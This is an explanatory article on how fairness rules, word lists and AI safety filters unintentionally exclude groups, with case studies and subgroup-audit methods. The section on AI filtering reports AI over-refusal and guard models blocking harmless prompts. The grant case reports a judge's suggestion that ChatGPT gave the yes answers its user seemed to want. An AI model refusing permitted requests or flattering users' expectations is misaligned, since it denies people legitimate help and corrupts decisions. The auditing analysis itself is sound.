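# How fairness rules and safety filters exclude groups nobody meant to exclude, and how to audit for it

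## What it means for a protective filter to exclude the wrong people

A filter is any rule, word list or model that decides which text, images, requests or people get through. Companies and governments build many filters to protect people, for instance to stop employers from hiding job ads from women or to keep abuse off a forum. Unintended exclusion happens when such a filter blocks or leaves out a group its designers did not consider. The filter may work well for everyone they did consider, which is one reason the problem can go unnoticed for a long time.

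### Google's "unknown gender" box

US federal law forbids discrimination by sex or race in advertising for jobs and housing. Google announced in *Upcoming update to housing, employment, and credit advertising policies* (Spencer, 2020) that it would stop advertisers of jobs, housing and credit from targeting or excluding people by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had worked with the company to bring Google's policies closer to the Fair Housing Act, according to HUD's *Department Issues Statement on Major Online Advertiser's Efforts* (2020). The rule took effect on October 19, 2020, and Google's *Update to Personalized advertising policies* (2020) limited it to the United States and Canada.

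Google's advertising tools sort people into three gender groups: male, female and unknown. All three are ticked by default, and advertisers can untick any of them. In their account settings, users can choose male, female or "rather not say", or enter a custom gender. Google put everyone who entered a custom gender into "unknown", along with everyone who declined to answer and everyone whose gender its software could not infer. Its enforcement stopped job, housing and credit ads that excluded men or women, but not ads that excluded "unknown".

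In February 2021, *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People*, published by the technology news outlet The Markup, identified two YouTube job ads that excluded people of unknown gender. One was for FedEx and the other for Dewey Pest Control, a chain based in California. The evidence came from Ad Observer, a New York University project that collects Google's explanations of why a person saw an ad. Those explanations showed that both employers had targeted by gender, but not which gender, and Google spokesperson Elijah Lawal then confirmed the exclusion. Google looked further and found about 100 advertisers, out of many thousands, that had done the same with housing, credit or job ads. Lawal promised to change policy and enforcement within weeks.

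Google's written policy already forbade advertisers from excluding people for being transgender or gender nonconforming in any ad, but Lawal conceded that the checkbox had let them do it anyway. An auditor who read only the policy would have found nothing wrong.

Nobody has established what the advertisers intended. FedEx declined to comment on its recruiting, and Dewey did not reply to The Markup. Google's current help pages suggest how an employer could have chosen the same setting innocently. *Exclude demographic segments* presents exclusions as a way to make advertising more efficient and explains that advertisers can exclude people whose traits Google has not identified. An employer that wanted to pay only for viewers with a known profile could have unticked the "unknown" box without thinking about nonbinary people. But someone had to untick it, because "unknown" is selected by default,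 according to Google's *About demographic targeting*, which also warns that excluding it may hide ads from a substantial number of people.

Intent matters much more in court than to a jobseeker, who doesn't see the ad either way. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told The Markup that deliberately excluding nonbinary people could arguably count as sex discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, though no case had tested the point.

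Google has since stopped job, housing and credit advertisers from excluding people of unknown gender. Its undated page *FAQs related to the update to the Personalized advertising policy* requires these advertisers to leave male, female and unknown all switched on, but still lets them exclude "unknown" for age and parental status. Advertisers in other fields can still exclude people of unknown gender.

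### Four causes

Several things can produce an exclusion like this, and they call for different repairs.

A rule may leave out a category of people. Google offered four gender options at sign-up, reduced them to three boxes, and then recognized only two protected groups in its enforcement system, which excluded people with a custom gender. *Beyond the Boolean* (2023) summarizes work by Rena Bivens and Oliver Haimson that found the same pattern across social media, where a binary idea of gender persists even on platforms with free-text gender fields. *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* (2021), a study of devices that estimate body composition, argues that adding a third option helps only if the underlying algorithm changes too. It cites Facebook, which offered users many genders while its advertising logic still used only male and female.

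Other filters exclude the wrong people because they respond to a word or style associated with a group. The crudest is a blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word. Trained models can make the same mistake. People write a great deal of hate about certain groups, so those groups' names appear often in hateful training examples, and a model learns to treat the names as evidence of hate. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services frequently relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The two model dates they list, for Google's and OpenAI's services, are both from 2023, so the finding describes an older generation of classifiers. Style can cause the same problem. Earlier research they cite found that surface features of African-American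 English correlated with hate-speech labels.

Stand-ins also appear in advertising. Facebook did not collect users' race, but it offered advertisers a category called "African American multicultural affinity". The Markup reported that in May 2020 a Wisconsin care agency used this category to choose who would see a job ad, and also excluded everyone over 54. Google's ban on ZIP codes makes sense because an address is also a fairly good guide to race in much of the United States.

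A rule that checks one attribute at a time cannot detect when a subgroup (a group defined by several attributes together) does badly while each larger group it belongs to does well. For example, an ad could reach plenty of women, plenty of Black people and plenty of people over 60, but hardly any older Black women. David Brody, an attorney at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, described to The Markup how this might happen on Facebook. The delivery algorithm could mistake behavior that reflects older Black women's circumstances for their preference, then apply that preference to similar users. Brody was proposing a mechanism and gave no measurements.

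The remaining cause is a fix for one group that excludes another. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted men and women to see its ads equally often. Over 31 weeks in 2024, users labeled male received 55.0% of the views that went to users labeled male or female in the campaign Google tuned for clicks. The usual fix is to split the budget between one campaign aimed at men and another aimed at women. Google does not let advertisers separately target users whose gender it labels "unknown", so the split campaigns reach none of them. According to earlier research cited in the paper, those users are more likely than others to be nonbinary or poor.

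The usual measure doesn't capture the loss of users whose gender is unknown. It divides male views by male plus female views, so a campaign that reaches 500 men, 500 women and nobody else gets a perfect score of 0.5. Corpus and Koenecke therefore tried a version that includes unknown users by adding them to the men's campaign part of the time and to the women's campaign the rest of the time. They ran it for six weeks in early 2025, alongside single-gender campaigns.

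| Share of views going to users labeled male | Original | Men and women targeted separately | Unknown users kept in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign tuned for clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Campaign tuned for use of the website | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

In the click campaign, the inclusive version changed the gender balance only slightly, within the margin of error. In the other campaign, the inclusive version came closest to an even split, while the single-gender version overshot. The inclusive version also cost less per view than targeting men and women separately. Deciding whether to accept a weaker gender correction to keep users of unknown gender in the audience means deciding who is disadvantaged, and an advertiser who looks only at the male and female columns makes that decision without noticing.

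Corpus and Koenecke agree that Google's gender labels erase nonbinary people, but they advise against adding finer ones. A "nonbinary" label that advertisers could select would threaten those users' privacy and make them easier to single out. They would rather have platforms show users the labels inferred about them and let users change them.

### Where AI systems filter

A chatbot has several filters, and any of them can exclude a group. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes developers placing safeguards at training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses.

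The earliest protective filter is the pretraining filter, which removes documents before a language model learns from them. Developers use it to keep out material such as instructions for weapons or offensive text. A filter based on sexual vocabulary can remove a support forum for gay teenagers along with pornography.

In the next stage, refusal training, human raters score a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the answers they preferred, including refusals of dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues note that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. If raters regularly mark down frank answers about a subject such as transgender health care, the model can learn to avoid the whole subject, even though nobody wrote a rule against it.

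Guard models label a chatbot's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested one called Jev, which scores each prompt for harmfulness and blocks those above an upper threshold. Prompts in a middle band go to the chatbot, and Jev then checks the reply. The experiment included harmless prompts from XSTest, a test set in which some questions only sound dangerous. Without Jev, a keyword search counted three refusals of these harmless prompts, but one was a benign answer about pineapples joining political parties that the search had wrongly flagged. Jev blocked 24 of the harmless prompts before they reached the chatbot. It also stopped 181 of the unsafe prompts in the same set. To a user, a block by Jev and a refusal by the chatbot would both look like the chatbot declining to answer, but retraining the chatbot would not unblock those 24 prompts.

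Guard models may also check more than the user's question. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic runs its safety checks on everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. An audit that varies only the typed question will miss those cases.

A wrongful block that a filter's designers foresaw and accepted is not an unintended exclusion, though one can dispute their decision. Anthropic expected the biology classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to misfire often on legitimate biologists' questions, which would then go to a less capable model. It accepted this because it judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

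The last place is platform moderation, where a website's own classifiers and human moderators decide which posts stay up. Platforms and chatbots share some tools. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's moderation service also filters hate speech for ChatGPT, so one skewed classifier can affect a person in both places.

Developers increasingly combine layers of protection against misuse, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is sensible, but the layers' mistakes can add up. Suppose three filters each wrongly block 2% of one group's harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the group loses about 5.9% of its harmless requests (1 − 0.98³). If the same words trigger the errors in all three, the total stays near 2%, but fixing only one filter helps nobody because the other two still block the same requests.

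### Names for the errors

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter blocks. For example, a woman writes "as a black mother, I loved this book", and the review site deletes her comment. A false negative is a harmful item that the filter lets through, such as a post on a neighborhood forum that calls a family subhuman without using a slur. Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request, such as when a teenager asks a chatbot how to tell their parents they are gay and it declines to discuss sexuality.

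A filter under-protects a group when it lets through abuse aimed at that group but stops the same abuse aimed at others. For example, a school's chat software might remove an insult about Muslim pupils but leave up the same insult about transgender pupils. The software could have a low overall error rate and still leave the transgender pupils unprotected.

The same group can suffer from both kinds of error. All five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested missed veiled hate speech, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The services also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate, and harmless content related to LGBTQIA+ people. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors, because a stricter setting catches more of the abuse but also deletes more of the group's own posts.

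### Losing access and disappearing from the record

Some exclusions deprive a person of something specific, such as a job ad, an answer or a place in a conversation, and the person may never find out. Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School told The Markup, speaking of discriminatory advertising, that "you don't even know what you don't see." The complaint process is often meant for someone else. Google's *Employment in personalized advertising* lets an advertiser appeal when Google flags an ad, but that doesn't help a jobseeker who never saw one. For AI services, it can be even less clear how to appeal. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers apply while their models are running, found no documented appeals process for refusals by Anthropic's safety classifiers.

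Other exclusions remove people from the material that later decisions depend on. A pretraining filter does this when it discards what a community has written about itself, so the model learns about that community from outsiders. Audits can do this too. The leading methods for auditing ad delivery leave out anyone without a demographic label, as Corpus and Koenecke point out, so "unknown" users are missing from the research as well as from the audience. At Facebook, an internal study reportedly found bias against users in the African American affinity category. The company made adjustments, then shut down further research on the grounds that the category was not supposed to represent race. In 2020 it abolished the affinity categories, which voting-rights groups and Black health advocates had been using to reach people.

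Lost access is usually easier to restore than writing left out of a model's training data. Once Google requires advertisers to keep the "unknown" box ticked, the next job ad can reach the people in that category. When a community's writing was left out of training, somebody must first notice that it is missing and then train the model further on it.

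## Recorded cases of rules and word lists that shut people out

In April 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe found they could not open accounts with AOL, then a large internet provider. AOL's profanity filter searched for obscene strings of letters, and the town's name contains one, starting at the second letter. As a stopgap, AOL had residents spell it "Sconthorpe". Engineers still call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem.

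AOL's filter looked for a string anywhere, even inside a longer word. Matching only whole words fixes that and lets Scunthorpe through. It doesn't help a person whose surname is Gay, or a page about breast cancer, because the listed word is there but has an innocent meaning. Most of the cases below are of this harder kind. Unlike many others, the people of Scunthorpe could also see that they had been refused, so they could complain.

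### School and library web filters

The US Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools and libraries that take certain federal internet subsidies to block obscene images and, on children's computers, images harmful to minors. Many buy commercial software that sorts websites into categories, and an administrator chooses which categories to block.

A team led by the physician Caroline Richardson tested seven such products in 2002. At the least restrictive setting, they blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites on average. At the most restrictive, they blocked only slightly more pornographic sites (91%) but far more health sites (24%). Even at the least restrictive setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health sites found by searching for some terms related to sexuality, such as "condoms" and "gay", roughly seven times the overall rate.

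A filter's categories can exclude people without any faulty word matching. In 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union asked students across the United States to check whether their schools blocked websites for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, and later sued a school district in Camdenton, Missouri. The district's filter put supportive sites about gay people in a category called "sexuality", which the district blocked. Sites that condemned homosexuality tended to fall under "religion", which it did not block. The district argued that students could ask it to unblock individual sites, but a teenager who is not out has good reason not to ask a school official. In 2012 a federal judge ordered the district to stop using the filter as configured.

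The problem has lasted longer than those products. The Markup found in 2024 that some US school districts still blocked suicide-prevention and LGBTQ support sites.

### Advertisers' word lists

Many companies give an ad-verification firm a list of words to avoid so that their ads don't appear next to, say, a report of a massacre. The industry calls this brand safety. The firm's software scans each web page before an ad appears on it. If the page contains a listed word, the advertiser doesn't bid for the space, and the publisher sells it for less or not at all.

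These lists have often included the names of groups. In 2019 the publisher Vice Media said it would no longer let advertisers block 25 words on its sites, including "gay" and "Muslim". The same year CHEQ, a firm that sells ad verification, ran a typical blocklist over news sites and reported that the list wrongly flagged 73% of the neutral or positive stories in two LGBTQ outlets, *The Advocate* and *PinkNews*. Vice said in 2020 that its coverage of George Floyd's killing and the protests after it earned 57% less than its other news.

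Vice was selling ad space and CHEQ was selling a more sophisticated alternative to word lists, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. A general newspaper uses the word "gay" in a small share of its articles and loses little if advertisers avoid them. An LGBTQ newspaper uses it in most of its articles, so the same list comes close to an advertising boycott, even if no advertiser intended one. Readers can still see the existing articles, but the newspaper has less money to produce new ones.

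### Facebook and clothes for disabled people

Mighty Well, a company that makes clothing for people with disabilities, sells a gray hoodie that lets immunocompromised wearers tell bystanders about their condition and ask for space. When the company tried to advertise the hoodie on Facebook, the platform's automated ad review rejected it under the policy on medical and health care products (Friedman, 2021, *Why Is Facebook Rejecting These Fashion Ads?*).

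Such a policy can help block the quack remedies that many people try to sell online, but the software apparently classified a product as medical because of a word about illness. It misclassified other companies' ads for adaptive clothing (clothes designed for disabled bodies) as pornography. At least six other small companies had the same trouble, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Algo Rejecting Clothing Ads Made For People With Disabilities*. One dealt with it every week, and another had hundreds of products rejected.

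Facebook told these companies that it had rejected an ad but not why, so they had to guess what to change. They could appeal one item at a time, though another automated system often handled these appeals. Slick Chicks, which makes underwear for people who have difficulty dressing, sent Facebook dozens of emails without success. According to FashionUnited, its founder then started a petition that gathered 1,000 signatures in three weeks, and Facebook lifted the ban. The founder of another adaptive brand, MagnaReady, told the same outlet that the company had struggled to place ads on social media since it started in 2013.

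Each successful appeal cleared only one product, and the same software still screened the next one. A small company also can't run a petition for every new product. An operator that had counted successful appeals by product type would have noticed that sellers in one small part of the clothing trade kept winning them.

### Facebook's "white men" and "black children"

Facebook's 2017 hate-speech rules left some people open to abuse. Angwin and Grassegger (2017) published Facebook's internal training documents for moderators in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*. One slide had a quiz question about which of three groups the rules protected, and the correct answer was white men, not female drivers or black children.

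Facebook's moderators protected a group from hate speech only if every trait in its description was on a list of protected traits. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Censor Rules Don't Protect 'Subset' Groups From Hate Speech* gives those traits as race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, and serious illness or disability. "White men" were protected because race and sex were both on the list. "Black children" and "female drivers" were not, because the list didn't include age or driving.

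Under this formula, adding a detail to a description could remove protection but never add it. Moderators would delete an attack on Black people but leave up the same attack on Black children. The formula also helps explain why Facebook left up a post in which Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, since he had named only a subset of Muslims. But Facebook removed a post in which Didi Delgado, a Black activist in Boston, called all white people racist, and it suspended Delgado's account for seven days.

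Facebook said it aimed to apply the same standards of protection worldwide, and a formula does help thousands of moderators in different countries reach the same answer. Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, objected to the color-blind principle itself. In a comment reproduced by Stanford CIS, she said it would "protect the people who least need it" at the expense of those who need it. A company could solve the subset problem by protecting any group whose description includes at least one protected trait, which would cover both white men and Black children. The rule would still be color-blind, so this would not answer Citron's objection.

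Facebook made a narrower fix by adding age to its list of protected traits, according to a follow-up by ProPublica. The change protected Black children but not female drivers. Later versions of the policy gave occupations some protection when a post mentions them together with a protected trait.

The written rule explains only part of what users experienced. For the same follow-up, ProPublica asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 posts, and the company admitted that its moderators had got 22 wrong. An auditor who tested only the rule would have missed those mistakes, just as one who read only Google's advertising policy would have missed the "unknown gender" box.

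### TikTok's protection from bullying

In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked moderation guidelines from TikTok. Köver and Reuter reported in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* that the platform had told moderators to mark videos by people it considered vulnerable to bullying and to limit how many others saw them. The guidelines named autism, Down syndrome, facial disfigurement and even "a birthmark, slight squint and etc.", as quoted in The Next Web's *TikTok limited the reach of users with visible disabilities* (2019). The list of vulnerable people also included fat and queer users.

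Business Insider described two ways TikTok limited the reach of disabled users' videos. Moderators classed the videos as "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country of upload. For users they judged especially vulnerable, TikTok also kept a video out of the main "For You" feed once it passed a certain number of views. Most people find videos on TikTok through that feed, so a video could start to become popular and then stop spreading for no reason its maker could see.

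Fewer viewers probably do mean fewer bullies. But the policy did harm by hiding people's videos, and a count of abusive comments would have made that look like a success, because a video that nobody sees attracts no abuse. The policy also penalized only the people TikTok wanted to protect, not the bullies.

A TikTok spokesperson admitted to Netzpolitik that the company had used the policy early on, but said it was never meant to last and that the company had changed the rules after concluding that the approach was wrong. According to Tubefilter (2019), the leaked documents showed the guidelines still in force in September 2019, about three months before the story broke. Users had no way to discover the rule before the leak, because a disabled creator with few viewers looks just like a creator whose videos aren't very good.

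### The Pentagon's image list

On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, which the order described as discrimination. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave the military until early March to take down online content that promoted diversity.

Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025), in the Associated Press report *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, described a database of images that the military had marked for removal, including images of the *Enola Gay*, the plane that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The most likely explanation is a search for the word "gay" that ignored context, as The Daily Beast's *Pete Hegseth Banned Images of 'Enola Gay' Plane in DEI Crackdown* also concluded. Other entries fit that explanation, including photos of a California dredging project where an engineer had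 the surname Gay and a photo of biologists recording the gender of fish.

These oddities got most of the attention but were a small part of the list, which mostly concerned women and minorities, including the first women to pass the Marine Corps' infantry training. Whether those women belonged on the list depends on what the order meant by promoting diversity. A better search program could not have settled that, because they were not flagged by an accident of spelling.

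US officials confirmed that the database was real, according to WBHM's *War heroes are among 26,000 images flagged for removal*. Images on the list had not necessarily been removed. LAist reported that one official told the AP the list might not be final and could reach 100,000 images and posts once the military had gone through social media and other websites. The Philadelphia Inquirer looked up about two dozen entries connected with the Philadelphia area for *Some of the 26,000 images marked for removal* (2025) and found a mixture of error pages and photos of DEI events, so the search also caught material the order was meant to remove.

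Pentagon spokesperson John Ullyot defended the removals, praised the department's rapid compliance, and said it would correct the rare cases in which staff had removed content outside the directive's scope. Another spokesperson, Sean Parnell, later blamed some of the wrongful removals on AI tools and other software and promised to restore the content. The military had removed content first and planned to correct mistakes afterward, which left the public to find them.

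### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A court case has produced a much fuller record of another removal. In early April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described how officials chose which grants to cancel.

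NEH staff first rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection to DEI, environmental justice and what another of Trump's orders called gender ideology. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over. They came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had created to cut spending, and neither had experience awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of "Detection Codes", including "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under headings such as "Craziest Grants".

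Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT, whose default model was GPT-4o, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, followed by an explanation, in under 120 characters. He gave it no definition of DEI and admitted that he didn't know how it interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

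Because the question included the words "at all", almost any connection to DEI was enough for a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's plan for an "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a history of how the plastics industry changed building codes. It also answered yes for many projects only because they were about a minority. A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people during Reconstruction, counted as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights.

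Two of the grants are close to a matched pair, meaning two test inputs that differ only in the group they mention. One would have paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences. The other was for discussions of war literature among veterans and serving troops and, in separate forums, residents of West Texas. ChatGPT answered yes for the first because the project recognized the contributions of Chinese Americans, and no for the second because it "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a true matched pair would give, but ChatGPT's explanations suggest that ethnicity made the difference.

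Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to choose grants for cancellation. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that they came from ChatGPT. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, so they canceled roughly 97%. They had labeled 1,057 of the canceled grants as DEI. They canceled several hundred others without that label, so a "no" from ChatGPT did not save a grant. A more accurate classifier might therefore not have changed many of the outcomes, although it would have changed many of the labels.

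The government argued that it was carrying out the president's orders and cutting discretionary spending. It said that an elected administration may set priorities, reward merit, end preferential treatment and reduce waste, and that the government has no duty to subsidize every kind of speech. It denied classifying grants by protected characteristics. It also said that McDonald had made the final decisions, and that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT.

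The plaintiffs were scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders. They argued that the government had punished people for their viewpoints, singled out projects because of the race, sex or religion of the people studied, and let DOGE use a power that Congress had given NEH's chair. The Authors Guild brought its suit on behalf of all the roughly 1,400 grant holders.

In May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on all three points. She accepted that a new administration may change what it funds in future, but not that it may cancel existing grants for these reasons. Congress had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal communities, so DOGE had treated one of the agency's legal purposes as a defect. McMahon also rejected the attempt to blame ChatGPT. Fox had chosen the tool and written the question, and the government could not point to one case in which he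 had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and spared the grant. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations, but not to pay out the money immediately. PBS reported that evening that it was not yet clear whether the government would appeal.

McMahon also suggested that the repeated requests may have prompted ChatGPT to produce the yes that Fox seemed to want, with reasons to match. That is plausible, but nobody tested it. Someone could test it by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a neutral question, such as which of several topics a project mainly concerns, and counting how many answers change.

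Only some of these exclusions were unintended. Fox defended the label on the Colfax documentary in testimony, saying the film was "focused on a singular race", so by his standard ChatGPT labelled it correctly. But apparently nobody wanted to cancel the whale skeleton project for promoting diversity. An auditor who reported a single error rate for the whole list would be counting policy disagreements and tool errors together.

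The public learned all this only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. After McMahon ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more, including Fox's prompt, which is needed to explain the whale example.

### Causes and checks

Some cases have more than one cause, and the table gives the main one. Facebook's hate-speech rule omitted age as a category and also judged each trait separately. Judging traits separately did more damage, since adding age did not protect female drivers. TikTok's policy is grouped with fixes for one group that exclude another, although it excluded the same people it was meant to help.

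| Case | Main cause | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| AOL and Scunthorpe | Reacts to a word | Run the filter over a list of place names and surnames before launch |
| School and library web filters | Reacts to a word or topic | Measure blocking of health and LGBTQ support sites separately, at every setting |
| Advertisers' word lists | Reacts to a word | Compare the share of harmless articles blocked at LGBTQ or minority outlets and at general ones |
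| Facebook's adaptive-clothing ads | Reacts to a word or image | Submit the same garment with and without a reference to disability, and count successful appeals by product type |
| Facebook's hate-speech rule | Checks one attribute at a time | Take a post that moderators would delete, add a detail such as age or occupation to the group, and see whether they still delete it |
| TikTok's bullying policy | A fix that excludes | Track the reach of the protected users' videos as well as the abuse they receive |
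| Pentagon image list | Reacts to a word | Have people read a random sample of the hits for each search term before anything comes down |
| Humanities grants | Reacts to a word or topic | Define the criterion, swap the group named in a description, and compare a sample of answers with the full applications |

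## Choosing which groups to test

An audit can only reveal gaps between groups that the auditor chose to compare. Most auditors start from a fixed list, usually the groups that discrimination law protects. Filter designers tend to start from the same list, so it contains the groups they already had in mind. An audit that compared only men and women would have found nothing wrong with Google's "unknown" box.

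Adding the missing groups helps, but even a complete list can fail if the auditor checks one attribute at a time.

### Fair to each race and each sex

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel et al., 2018) gives the example of a population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each race. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else.

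| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a rule admits half the applicants of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women or white men. An auditor who compares only races or only sexes will see equal admission rates and miss the exclusion. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts to favor one party.

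Group averages can hide unequal error rates in the same way. Suppose half the people in each cell are qualified. The classifier then wrongly accepts half of the unqualified men and half of the unqualified women, but it accepts every unqualified Black man and no unqualified Black woman.

The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar unintended violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) still treat the problem as active.

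### How much a small group counts

A classifier has statistical parity if it accepts the same share of every group. Kearns and colleagues extend this idea to a large collection of subgroups. For each subgroup g, they multiply two numbers:

- α(g), the share of the population that belongs to g
- β(g), the gap between the acceptance rate in g and the acceptance rate overall

The classifier passes if α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ for every subgroup in the collection, where γ is a tolerance the auditor picks. For Black women in the table, α is 0.25 and β is 0.5, so the product is 0.125. For women as a whole, β is 0, so the product is 0.

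Parity is a poor standard for a filter that removes abuse, because the filter should block more posts from a group of spammers than from a group of gardeners. Kearns and colleagues also define a version for false positives, which fits better. In that version, β is the gap in false positive rates, and α is the share of all items that are both harmless and from the group.

Multiplying by group size can hide the exclusion of a small group. Suppose a hiring tool accepts half of all applicants but rejects every member of a group that makes up 1% of them. That group scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, so the tool passes. A group that makes up half the applicants would get the same score if its acceptance rate were one percentage point off the average.

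Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lets an auditor ignore small groups. They allow this because nobody can reliably estimate a rate from a handful of people. That is a reason to be uncertain about how the tool treats a small group, but not to pass the tool. Since unintended exclusion often affects small groups, an auditor should report the gap in rates and the group's size separately.

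Popoola and Sheppard describe another way to handle small groups, in a newer measure that compares how a model's explanations treat different subgroups. The measure pulls each small group's noisy estimate toward the average, then gives extra weight to the worst-treated groups. Both techniques should work for block rates too, although pulling estimates toward the average can also shrink a real gap.

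### Searching for groups that nobody listed

With two yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can check all four cells. With 18, there are 262,144 cells, and about 387 million possible groups if a group's definition can leave some attributes out. Checking groups one at a time soon becomes impractical as attributes are added.

Kearns and colleagues turned the search into the problem of predicting the classifier's decision about each person using only attributes such as race, sex and age group. In the example above, no rule based on race alone or sex alone is right more than half the time, but the rule "Black women rejected, everyone else accepted" is right 75% of the time. A rule that beats chance like this picks out people whom the classifier treats differently. Conversely, if any sizeable subgroup has a large gap, some rule based on these attributes will beat chance.

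Computer scientists call this game weak agnostic learning. It is "weak" because the rule only has to do slightly better than chance, and "agnostic" because nobody assumes that a perfect rule exists. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing for subgroups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Their proof covers classifiers that accept half of all people, and the search may find a gap only about half as large as the biggest one.

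Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve this learning problem in every case, even for groups as simple as "female, over 60 and disabled". Because of the equivalence, no efficient audit can guarantee that it will find a mistreated subgroup whenever one exists. Collecting more data would not remove the difficulty, which comes from the number of groups to search.

Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often work well on real data, even for learning problems that are hard in the worst case. An auditor can use them to train a simple model that predicts the filter's decisions from people's attributes alone. To look for false positives, the auditor trains the model only on harmless items. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, as part of a method for training fairer classifiers.

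If the search finds a subgroup, the auditor can check the gap on fresh data. A mistreated subgroup may still exist even if the search finds nothing. The search also can't find a group that the spreadsheet doesn't record. If the only values for sex are "male" and "female", no method will reveal that the filter blocks nonbinary people.

No filter that makes mistakes can be fair to every conceivable subgroup, because anyone could define a group as "the people this filter wrongly blocked", and the filter's false positive rate for that group would be 100%. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its data instead of a real pattern. They therefore limit the search to groups that a fairly simple rule can define from people's attributes. This limit allows a group such as "women over 60 who use a screen reader" and excludes a list of 212 names drawn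 up after seeing the results.

### New York City's hiring audits

A law that requires bias audits can itself exclude groups unintentionally. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the software every year and must publish a summary.

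NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In a worked example from the rules implementing the law, software scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

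Auditors must calculate the ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, so they would catch the gerrymandered classifier in the table above. But they don't have to test other groups, so an employer could publish an audit that showed no disparities even if the software rejected every applicant over 50 or every disabled applicant. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links the omission of disability, pregnancy and age to industry lobbying.

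Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's other worked example, which has 2,571 applicants, the software selected 7 of 17 Native American women. Their ratio is 0.789, the only one below 0.8. These women are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could have left that ratio out, along with the ratios for Native American men, Native Americans as a whole, and Pacific Islander women.

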